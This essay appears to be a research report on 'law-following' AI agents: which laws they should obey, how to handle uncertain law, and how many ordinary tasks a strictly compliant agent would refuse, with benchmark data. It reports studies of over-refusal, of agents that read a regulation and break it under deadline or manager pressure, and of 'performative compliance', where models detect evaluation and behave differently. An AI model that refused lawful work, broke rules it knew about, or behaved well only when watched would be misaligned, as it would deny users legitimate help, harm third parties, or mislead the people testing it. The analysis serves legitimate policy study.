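O'Keefe and colleagues consider constitutional law, the central parts of criminal law, and basic tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, much more important than niche subjects. They don't list the laws an agent should follow, and they leave that choice, and how rigorously the agent should follow them, to future research. Their research agenda has no separate question about obsolete laws.

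They ask when an agent should be able to do something it predicts may be unlawful, and answer "probably not 'never'". They cite the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials adopt some broad rules because such rules are easy to draft and administer, without expecting anyone to enforce them fully. This reasoning could excuse an agent from applying an obsolete law, but someone would have to decide which laws are obsolete.

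An example in *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) shows how much the choice of laws matters. A startup founder gives the company's work to a team of AI agents. One collects material from other companies' websites, another searches patents for prototype ideas, and a third writes revenue forecasts for investors. Kolt points out that the agents may break the websites' terms, infringe patents or mislead investors. The table adds details to these tasks and includes a request to advertise the startup with unstamped flyers.

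| Task | All law | Criminal law only | Felonies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy public web pages from a site whose terms forbid it | Refuse | Probably do it | Probably do it |
| Build a prototype that uses a patented invention without a license | Refuse | Do it | Do it |
| Arrange for someone to put unstamped flyers in mailboxes | Refuse | Refuse | Do it |
| Give investors a forecast based on invented sales | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

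An agent that obeyed only criminal law would refuse to put a flyer in a mailbox but could infringe a patent, which might do far more damage. Requiring the agent to avoid only felonies has a similar problem. Lying to a customs officer about an apple can be a felony, while a first drunk-driving offense is usually a misdemeanor. A list of serious crimes chosen for the harm they do would make more sense than either rule.

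California and New York have already included short lists like this in their AI safety laws. Kolt and colleagues note that these laws refer to the risk of an AI model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The laws are aimed at developers and do not specify which requests agents should refuse.

Someone also has to choose whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including the law where the user is, where the servers are, and where the agent's actions affect people. Suppose a user in Nevada asks an agent to enter them in a licensed online poker game. The game is legal in Nevada, but online gambling is a crime in Washington State. If the agent's servers were in Washington and it had to obey the law there, it would refuse.

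### Helping users break the law

Suppose a user applying for a federal job asks an agent to write that he has a degree he doesn't have. If the agent only has to avoid committing crimes itself, it could write the false sentence and leave him to submit the form. If it also has to avoid helping with crimes, it would refuse to write the sentence. Under either rule, it would refuse to submit the form for him.

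A rule that covered only the agent's own acts would be easy to evade, because the user could always do the last step. It would also hold the agent to a lower standard than a human assistant, since federal law treats people who knowingly help with a crime as guilty of it.

But a ban on helping with crimes can also go too far. Suppose a user asks where the old path on the Grand Teton leaves the official trail. An agent under such a ban would refuse if he said he planned to run down the path, but a user who gives no reason could be a volunteer repairing the trail or someone who read about Michelino Sunseri's conviction. To convict someone of helping with a federal crime, prosecutors generally have to prove that the person intended to help it succeed. An agent that refused every question whose answer could help someone commit a crime would therefore refuse far more than the law requires of people.

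### What to do when the law is unclear

A user asks an agent to log in to a streaming service with his sister's password. This is arguably a crime, because it is unclear whether her permission is enough to make it legal. An agent that refuses whenever an act might be illegal would decline, but one that refuses only when an act is clearly illegal would log in.

Between these extremes, the agent could refuse when the probability that an act is illegal exceeds a threshold. If it estimates a 20 percent chance that using the password is a crime, it would refuse under a 5 percent threshold but not under a 50 percent one. The threshold could be lower for crimes that do more harm. For example, it is sensible to refuse over a 5 percent chance of assisting a murder, but not over the same chance of misusing a mailbox.

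The agent also needs a way to estimate that probability. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it rely on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict how a court would rule. They say it shouldn't count the possibility of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon, because none of these makes an act legal.

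Under this approach, the agent predicts what courts would decide, not whether prosecutors would bring a case. It therefore can't assume that sharing a personal streaming password is legal just because nobody has ever been charged for it. But the lack of charges leaves the agent with few rulings to base a prediction on. The method works worst for rarely prosecuted offenses, which are the ones critics of excessive criminal law worry about most.

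An agent that doubts whether a request is legal could sometimes settle the matter by asking the user a question. Suppose a woman wants a reminder to take her father his Vicodin. Handing him the pills is arguably a crime if he lives elsewhere, so an agent that refuses at any doubt would decline. If it asked and learned that he lives with her, it could set the reminder.

Refusing in doubtful cases could also be unfair. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in the report on the 2025 workshop that an agent might learn that men commit more violent crimes than women and refuse a man's request that it would accept from a woman. An agent with a very low threshold for refusing would be especially prone to this, because a slight difference in suspicion could change its answer.

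### Offenses that require willfulness

To break a law willfully, a person usually has to know that the act is unlawful. The Supreme Court held in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about selling guns without a license, that they don't have to know which law they are breaking. Tax crimes are harder to prove because, under *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a sincere misunderstanding of the tax law is a defense, even if it is unreasonable.

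An AI agent that tells its user about a law can change whether she is guilty of breaking it. The parent with the yard-sale notices probably commits no crime if she puts them in mailboxes without knowing that this is illegal. But if an agent tells her about the law and she does it anyway, she acts willfully, which makes it a crime. Her chat history could be evidence against her.

The warning doesn't make her guilty by itself, because she can still mail the notices or slide them under doors. It also doesn't prove that she knew the law, because AI systems sometimes invent legal rules and she might sincerely believe this one was mistaken. But courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if they knew it, so refusing to check would be risky.

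An agent could keep her innocent by saying nothing, but that would be a bad rule. She would probably want to know, and the notices would still end up in the mailboxes. A user could also benefit from staying ignorant and letting the agent do things the user would be guilty of doing knowingly.

The agent also has to decide whether to help her. There are at least three ways to handle the mental element:

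| Request | Use the user's state of mind | Treat the agent as a person who knows the law | Ignore mental elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange the delivery of yard-sale notices to mailboxes for a parent who doesn't know the law | Help | Refuse | Refuse |
| File a tax return without $500 of bank interest for a user who sincerely believes it isn't taxable | Help | Refuse | Refuse |
| Send a friend a bottle of acetone to remove nail polish | Help | Help | Refuse |

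O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several ways to decide what an AI agent "knows". One is to count any information it receives during a task, and perhaps information that appears often in its training data. By that test, an agent trained on many copies of the United States Code would know most federal criminal statutes, so it could almost never claim ignorance of the law.

They also suggest that we may not need to determine an agent's mental state at all. For example, one crime they discuss is making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. An agent that never makes such statements obeys this law whatever its state of mind.

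Ignoring mental elements works for false statements but not for acetone, because every delivery of acetone would count as a crime if the sender's knowledge about illegal drugs didn't matter. Deleting old email could similarly count as obstruction, even if nobody intended to interfere with an investigation. The agent would therefore refuse many lawful tasks.

O'Keefe and colleagues offer a version that avoids much of this problem. The agent would commit an offense only if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. A reasonable person would not expect a friend's nail polish remover to end up in a drug laboratory, so the agent would not commit an offense in that case.

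The middle column of the table gives the most sensible results. It keeps the mental elements that concern facts and purposes, such as what the friend will do with the acetone, but assumes the agent knows the law. The agent would refuse to put the parent's notices in mailboxes, but it would explain why and offer to mail them.

This makes the agent stricter than the law is with the parent, who may do the same thing innocently, and perhaps stricter than the law would be with a human helper. Federal law punishes anyone who willfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves. Someone who knew the mailbox rule and persuaded an unsuspecting parent to break it could be guilty even though the parent was not. The law less clearly covers someone who only plans the route for a delivery that was the parent's idea.

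### Arguments against complete compliance

Kolt and colleagues expect AI systems to get better at following the law, but don't think perfect obedience should be the goal. They describe legal compliance as a minimum standard for safe and ethical AI. They argue that following every law strictly can be unjust or harmful, and that the legal system excuses some violations.

One of their examples is the necessity defense, which can excuse someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. Suppose a hiker with a broken leg has to take a closed path to reach help. An agent that applied the defense could guide her, but one that read only the ban on using the path would refuse because it didn't know enough law.

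Civil disobedience is harder to accommodate. A user might ask an agent to organize a sit-in at a business to protest an unjust law. The protesters would be trespassing, usually without a legal defense, so a strictly compliant agent would refuse no matter how good the cause. Kolt and colleagues argue that people's ability to resist the law is valuable and that AI systems that never resist it could create new problems.

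The workshop report adds that people often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. It also says that if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, rarely enforced rules could suddenly affect many people, even if legislators never intended such aggressive enforcement.

Kolt is more concerned with what happens as AI agents become more capable than people. Legislators and judges did not design existing law for such agents, and he expects the agents to help write, interpret and enforce the law. He warns that legal doctrine could become more centralized, more brittle and easier for AI agents to manipulate.

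*Law-Following AI* warns that if a single district judge could change how every law-following agent interpreted a statute, one mistaken ruling would affect all of them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

Another criticism is that developers may not be able to build such agents reliably. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. She notes that Spain already treats investment funds this way and Britain does something similar with authorized unit trusts. But she sees no good evidence that making AI systems obey the law is technically easier than making them follow human values.

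Hernandez Delgado worries most about "performative compliance", in which an agent follows the law during testing but breaks it when supervision is weaker. She cites experiments in which AI models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behavior. If law-following agents did this, tests could overestimate how often they would refuse illegal requests in ordinary use. She therefore recommends testing agents in many situations and monitoring them after release.

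### Answering the objection that there are too many crimes

The simplest answer is to require the agent to obey fewer laws. In a comment on *Law-Following AI 1*, the first in the series of blog posts that introduced his proposal, O'Keefe wrote that he wanted AI to follow "some defined set" of human rules, and agreed that following all laws seemed "both hard and unnecessary". An agent that doesn't have to obey laws about mailboxes or feathers won't refuse tasks because of them, however many such laws there are.

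O'Keefe also doubted the stronger claim that the laws worth including are too few or too unimportant to matter. A commenter answered that an AI system that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously a good idea in all circumstances. This would be true of a system that cared about everyone's preferences, but an agent that serves only its user might help that user defraud someone else.

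Another answer is to interpret laws by their purpose. One question in the workshop report is whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, which relies mainly on a law's wording, or a purposivist, which also considers what the law is for. Under the ordinance in Greenfield, Missouri, against throwing things at people, a strict textualist would refuse to organize a neighborhood snowball fight, but a purposivist would probably help because the ordinance seems meant to prevent injuries.

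Even a purposivist agent won't excuse every minor offense. Banning possession of all blue jay feathers, including a seemingly harmless one found on a lawn, makes the law easier to enforce because officials usually can't tell whether a feather fell naturally or came from a bird that someone killed. The agent might therefore still refuse to help a user buy a feather.

Hernandez Delgado argues that both approaches have serious problems. An agent that follows only the wording may look for loopholes. For example, if it had to obey only criminal law, it could download $950 worth of albums, wait 180 days and download another $950 worth. It would stay below the $1,000 threshold for criminal infringement while still infringing copyright.

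An agent that follows a law's purpose has to decide what that purpose is. Hernandez Delgado thinks this requires moral and social judgment, which brings back the disagreements about values that following the law was supposed to avoid. Her criticism is strongest when a law has several competing purposes. In easier cases, past court decisions and the rest of the statute can limit the agent's choices. Courts also traditionally resolve serious ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favor, which would prevent the agent from stretching a vague law to cover more conduct.

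### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that mention illegal acts. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It required models to comply with applicable laws and prohibited "producing content that's illegal or directly taking illegal actions".

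They also quote Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a set of principles for training its Claude models. One principle was to choose the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity".

| Design choice | OpenAI's rule, 2025 | Anthropic's principle, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Which laws | All applicable laws | Any illegal activity, plus manipulation that may be legal |
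| Helping users | Mentions only the model's own content and actions | Includes planning, so it can cover help with a user's crime |
| Unclear law | No threshold | Compares possible responses and sets no threshold |
| Willfulness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's wording is closer to a strict rule because it prohibits illegal acts outright. Anthropic's principle only ranks responses, so a response with some connection to illegal activity could still rank first if the alternatives were worse. Other parts of the companies' rules may also affect which requests the models refuse, including requests for help with a crime.

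Anthropic published a revised constitution in January 2026. Kolt and colleagues report that the original borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, while the new version does not incorporate legal texts in this way. The new version is also meant to give more guidance on what to do when values conflict. Kolt and colleagues describe OpenAI's Model Spec as requiring compliance with applicable laws.

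A written rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear how well either company's models follow the law or whether they actively reason about it. Kolt and colleagues say developers generally do not design current AI systems to comply with the law. OpenAI's rule seems to cover the mailbox statute, but its models might still help the parent with her yard-sale notices.

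## Estimating how many ordinary tasks a strictly law-abiding AI agent would refuse

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how many ordinary tasks an AI agent would refuse if it never took part in a crime. The closest studies each test one kind of task, such as copying web pages, or one body of law, and they mostly concern contracts and regulations rather than crimes. Kolt and colleagues list testing legal compliance in real-world settings as one of the field's open questions.

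The alternative is to build an estimate from four parts:

1. The share of all requests that each kind of task makes up.
2. The chance that a task of that kind contains a criminal step.
3. The chance that the agent flags the task when it does.
4. The chance that the agent flags a lawful task by mistake.

The first two parts give the overall share of tasks with a criminal step. The rest is one line of arithmetic:

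share refused = (criminal share × chance of flagging) + (lawful share × chance of flagging by mistake)

This estimate is somewhat too high because it counts every flagged task as a refusal. An agent can often drop the illegal step and finish the task another way, for example by mailing the flyers.

### What people ask AI systems to do

Most requests are for text. Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with its Claude models by what they produced. Explanations, guidance and other conversational answers made up about a third, documents and other written work another third, and code and technical work about a sixth. The figures cover Claude's chat product and Cowork, which people use for longer tasks, but not Claude's coding agent.

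ChatGPT use looks similar. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses of personal accounts, with images and other multimedia making up 7.8 percent of messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers personal accounts through September 2026. It excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it probably understates business and technical work.

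Agents do more software work than chatbots do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that software tasks made up the largest share of Codex use among individuals, companies and OpenAI's own staff. In one week of June 2026, 60.3 percent of exchanges with Codex used at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9 percent for ChatGPT. The paper also cites a study of a browser agent that people used for shopping, travel and job applications, which involve more legal risk than debugging does.

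Most of the tools that developers publish for agents are also for software work. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 of these tools and found that 67 percent were for software development and IT. Another 18 percent were for finance and business management but made up only 5 percent of downloads, so the number of tools published for a field is a poor guide to how much people use them.

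*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that many users of ChatGPT's company accounts bring it legal, financial and tax work each week, but that these legally sensitive tasks make up a small share of their messages. Tax work is also seasonal. Anthropic found that tax conversations were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

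### Which crimes an agent could take part in

An agent that works only on a computer can't commit several of the most common human offenses because they require a body, so the estimate excludes them.

| Human offense | What an agent could do | Does it stay in the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Using illegal drugs | Order them, but not use them | Rarely |
| Drunk driving | Nothing | No |
| Shoplifting | Nothing | No |
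| Cheating on taxes or an insurance claim | Write or file the false statement | Yes |
| Buying something illegal to own, such as a blue jay feather | Place the order | Yes |
| Illegal downloading | Copy the files | Sometimes, since most personal downloading is only a civil violation |
| Lying to get a permit | Fill in the false answer | Yes |
| Illegal hiring | Screen applicants and prepare the paperwork | Sometimes, since much of employment law is civil |
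| Speeding | Drive the car | Only for self-driving cars |

Each entry needs checking because some violations are civil rather than criminal. An American employer who knowingly hires one person who lacks permission to work usually faces a civil penalty, while one who makes a practice of it commits a federal crime. A strictly compliant agent may prepare the paperwork for a single such hire, because it would be helping with a civil violation.

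Work tasks can also involve crimes that surveys of individuals rarely ask about. For example, a food company might ask an agent to design the label for a spaghetti sauce that contains less meat than the law requires. An agent that never saw the recipe would have no reason to refuse.

### A worked example

The next table applies Anthropic's rough shares to 6,000 tasks. Nobody has measured the rates in the third column, so they are assumptions chosen to average 1 percent.

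| What the task produces | Tasks | Assumed rate of criminal steps | Tasks with a criminal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, guidance and other answers | 2,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| Documents and other written work | 2,000 | 1.2% | 24 |
| Code and technical work | 1,000 | 1.0% | 10 |
| Everything else | 1,000 | 2.0% | 20 |
| **Total** | **6,000** | **1.0%** | **60** |

Explanations get a low rate because answering a question is rarely a crime, even when the answer could help someone commit one. The last row gets the highest rate because it could include purchases, applications and other acts that affect people outside the conversation.

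Now suppose that the agent flags 90 percent of the tasks with a criminal step and 5 percent of the lawful ones. For 10,000 tasks:

- 100 contain a criminal step, and the agent refuses 90 of them.
- 9,900 are lawful, and the agent refuses 495 of them.
- It refuses 585 in total, or 5.85 percent of all tasks.
- About 85 percent of its refusals (495 of 585) are false.

One percent is probably too high for most people's requests. Someone who gives an agent 10 tasks a day for 250 working days makes 2,500 requests a year, and 1 percent of those would be 25 crimes. The young adults in the Seattle study reported about 12 offenses each, probably over a year, and an agent could not have helped with many of them. If someone asked the agent to help with 3 of the 12, about 0.1 percent of their requests would involve a crime.

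The rate might be higher than that for two reasons, though there is no estimate of how much either would add. Surveys of offending leave out most regulatory crimes, and if the agent has to act like a person who knows the law, it must refuse some acts that its user could do innocently.

The result also depends on which laws the agent must obey and how sure it must be before it refuses. The table compares the example with two other rules. Under the narrow rule, the agent refuses only tasks that clearly involve a crime on a short list of serious ones, while under the strict rule it refuses whenever it has any real doubt that a task is legal. All the rates are again assumptions.

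| | Narrow rule | Worked example | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that the rule forbids | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Share of those that the agent flags | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Share of other tasks that it flags by mistake | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| **Tasks refused** | **1.1%** | **5.85%** | **17.5%** |
| Share of refusals that are mistaken | 93% | 85% | 83% |

The strict rule leads to about 16 times as many refusals as the narrow one. But the narrow rule has the highest share of mistaken refusals, because serious crimes are so rare among ordinary tasks that even a 1 percent error rate produces far more mistakes than correct refusals.

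Changing one assumption at a time shows which matters most. Each row starts from the 5.85 percent in the worked example.

| Assumption | Low value | Tasks refused | High value | Tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a criminal step | 0.1% | 5.09% | 3% | 7.55% |
| Criminal tasks flagged | 50% | 5.45% | 99% | 5.94% |
| Lawful tasks flagged by mistake | 1% | 1.89% | 15% | 15.75% |

The estimate depends most on how often the agent refuses lawful tasks by mistake, mainly because the plausible range for that rate is so wide. Adding one percentage point to the share of tasks that are criminal would raise refusals by 0.85 points, almost as much as adding one point to the mistake rate. But criminal tasks are unlikely to reach 15 percent of an ordinary user's requests, while the mistake rate could be that high.

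Most refusals in the example would be correct only if the agent mistakenly flagged fewer than about 0.9 percent of lawful tasks. A more accurate count of the crimes in the United States Code would do little to reduce these mistakes, except where it made the law easier to check.

Long tasks make mistakes more likely, because a strictly compliant agent judges each step. If it wrongly flags 0.5 percent of lawful steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a lawful task of 10 steps is:

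1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

For 50 steps, the chance is 22 percent. These figures are probably too high because they assume that errors are independent, and an agent that accepts one step of a tax return is likely to accept the next. But people are giving agents longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 25.6 percent of the individual Codex users they sampled had recently made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, up from 2.1 percent in December 2025.

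A low refusal rate can also affect many people. If the agent refused 5.85 percent of tasks and refusals were spread evenly, someone who gave it 20 tasks a week would have about a 70 percent chance of at least one refusal each week. Refusals would probably be uneven, with many more for a tax preparer in April than for a student checking an essay.

### Tests of mistaken refusals

The best evidence on mistaken legal refusals concerns web scraping, the automated copying of website content. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) asked six AI models to scrape the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites. The researchers checked each site's terms of service and its robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors what they may access. One or both prohibited scraping on 1,626 sites, and neither did on the other 269.

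When told only to scrape a page, five of the six models almost always went ahead even if the site prohibited it. The sixth, Grok, held back 11 percent of the time. Telling the models to comply with the site's rules helped some of them. Pasting in the text of the rules helped more and also reduced mistaken refusals by Claude and Gemini.

Imperial and colleagues report in their abstract that Claude Opus 4.6 refused to scrape 98.5 percent of the permitted sites, but that figure comes only from a prompt that told the model to ignore the site's rules. Claude refused almost everything under that prompt, including 99.7 percent of the prohibited sites, apparently because the wording sounded suspicious. The 98.5 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Claude refuses ordinary scraping, but the two figures together show that one phrase can make an agent stop distinguishing lawful tasks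 from unlawful ones.

The table puts some of the other results into the formula, with the same assumption that 1 percent of tasks break the rule.

| Who received which instruction | Did not scrape prohibited sites | Did not scrape permitted sites | Implied share of all tasks refused | Share of refusals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to comply | 40.1% | 16.4% | 16.6% | 98% |
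| Claude Opus 4.6, with the text of the rules | 83.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to comply | 26.8% | 12.6% | 12.7% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the text of the rules | 75.2% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 66% |
| People, bare instruction | 48.9% | 38.9% | 39.0% | 99% |

The assumed 5 percent for mistakes is therefore within the range of these results. But the test is only a rough guide to everyday tasks, because every prompt in the table except the last mentioned legal rules. An agent that has just read about terms of service has more reason to hesitate than one planning a birthday party. Breaking a website's terms is also usually a civil matter, which a strictly compliant agent could ignore.

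The human results come from 180 people who each decided, for each of 15 websites, whether to press a button to scrape it. They were only slightly less likely to scrape prohibited sites than permitted ones. They had nothing to gain from the scraping, so they may have been more cautious than someone who needed the data for work.

The estimate also depends heavily on which laws the agent must obey. About 86 percent of the popular websites in the sample prohibited scraping, so an agent that had to obey contracts as well as criminal law would correctly refuse most requests to scrape popular sites.

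*BLINDSPOT* (2026) measures mistaken refusals on longer tasks, separating justified refusals from over-refusals, in which an agent turns down a legitimate, safe request. Its criteria are whether an action breaks a policy or causes harm, so an agent could do well on it while helping with a harmless crime such as leaving unstamped flyers in mailboxes.

*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports the share of tasks in which an agent selects at least one restricted item, such as an image it has no license to use, and the share of tasks it completes. The completion rate matters because an agent could avoid all copyright infringement by refusing every task.

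### Whether agents notice the illegal step

The assumption that an agent flags 90 percent of criminal tasks is realistic when the request is openly illegal. Hernandez Delgado describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts that plainly asked for help violating the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts.

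Ordinary crimes are harder to spot, because the request usually sounds harmless. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 600 innocent requests that an agent could carry out either lawfully or by breaking European Union law. The requests covered data protection, copyright, consumer protection and three other subjects. The models acted lawfully in 38.1 to 55.3 percent of runs. Giving one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text of the relevant law made little difference.

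These results don't give a refusal rate, because Lichkovski and colleagues dropped every run in which the model failed to use the necessary tool, and some of those may have been refusals. In the worst category, only about 30 percent of runs remained. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The test's design is still useful for the estimate because every request had a lawful solution. Suppose a shop asks an agent to email a discount to its customers, some of whom have opted out of marketing. A law-abiding agent would leave those customers out and email the rest. If the agent itself would choose many of the illegal steps in everyday tasks, a more capable agent could obey the law while refusing few requests.

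### Why agents break rules they know about

An agent can also notice a rule and break it anyway. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as Penny, a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's Slack workspace, who had to choose one of five vendors for toner cartridges. A state regulation required vendors to have an environmental certificate for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The uncertified vendors also delivered faster.

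The experiment combined three wordings of the regulation with four levels of enforcement, from no mention of a fine to a likely fine of $7,200. Okamoto and colleagues ran each combination 25 times per model. The models' overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent.

That range makes the models look less law-abiding than they were. In one of the three wordings, using a certified vendor was "not mandatory", so a model that chose a cheaper, uncertified vendor broke no rule. When the regulation clearly required certification and the prompt mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time, and the other two complied in 96 and 83 percent of runs.

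Mentioning a small fine made some models less likely to comply. When Okamoto and colleagues added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance with the mandatory wording fell from 100 to 34 percent, and Gemma 4's fell from 100 to 48 percent. Choosing the cheapest vendor saved exactly $2,400, so with an audit unlikely, a company that cared only about money would take the chance. Similarly, a well-known study of daycare centers found that parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine. Five of the twelve models still complied every time.

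Pressure from people in the company had larger effects. The researchers tested it with a neutral wording, which described the regulation without a command:

- **A deadline.** When an employee said the purchase was urgent and the prompt mentioned a small fine, every model complied in 9 percent of runs or fewer.
- **A manager's permission.** When a manager had approved the use of any vendor, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and enforcement level.
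- **News of a fine.** When the prompt said that another company had received a fine, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8 to 92 percent.

Adding an instruction to follow all laws "regardless of user request" helped, but under a deadline only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to full compliance, while DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.7 and Gemma 4 stayed at zero.

In most of these failures, the model had noticed the rule. In 96 percent of 6,743 violations, it mentioned the regulation while recommending a vendor that didn't meet it. Among scraping agents, GPT-5.2, for example, opened the terms of service on 82.8 percent of prohibited sites when the prompt included the links, but refrained from scraping only 14.2 percent of them. When models explained why they had scraped a prohibited site, they most often said that robots.txt allowed it, and they disregarded the terms.

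Okamoto and colleagues tested one invented purchase, and the penalty was a fine rather than a criminal conviction, so the rates they found may not carry over to crimes. But those rates are good evidence that an agent's obedience varies with the conversation, since the same model can follow a rule every time in one and almost never in another.

This would barely change the refusal rate. If the agent in the worked example flagged 9 percent of criminal tasks instead of 90 percent, the share of all tasks it refused would fall only from 5.85 percent to 5.04 percent, but it would help with 91 of the 100 crimes instead of 10. A company that looked only at the refusal rate could easily mistake a cautious agent for a law-abiding one.

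### Self-driving cars and traffic law

Developers of self-driving cars already have to choose between making the cars obey the law exactly and making them drive as people do. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, the lead software engineer on Google's self-driving car project, told Reuters that the project's cars could go up to 10 miles per hour over the speed limit when other traffic was speeding, because driving much more slowly than everyone else could be dangerous.

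Tesla similarly chose to let cars running its Full Self-Driving Beta software roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour if they detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In February 2022, after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature.

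Millions of human drivers routinely roll through stop signs, usually without a ticket. Tesla had turned the habit into a software feature, which the regulator could tell the company to remove. The practice was also much harder to defend as a company's policy than as something individual drivers did.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now says that its driverless taxis follow posted speed limits. Tesla leaves more of the choice to the driver, who remains responsible for the car. In October 2025 it released a driving profile called Mad Max, which makes the car drive faster and change lanes more often than the other profiles do, and drivers soon posted videos of their cars going well over the limit. The same month, the federal regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's driving software had run red lights and driven on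 the wrong side of the road.

Waymo's approach makes trips slower, but it doesn't require the cars to refuse them. Ten miles of freeway take about 9.2 minutes at 65 mph and 8 minutes at 75 mph, so obeying a 65 mph limit adds a little over a minute. The delay would be more serious in a medical emergency.

A strictly compliant agent would have to keep to the speed limit in Texas but could speed on Michigan's state roads, where speeding isn't a crime.

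Waymo's cars still break some traffic rules. They received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped one after it made an illegal U-turn, but there was no driver to ticket. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, officers can instead send the manufacturer a notice that its car broke the rules.
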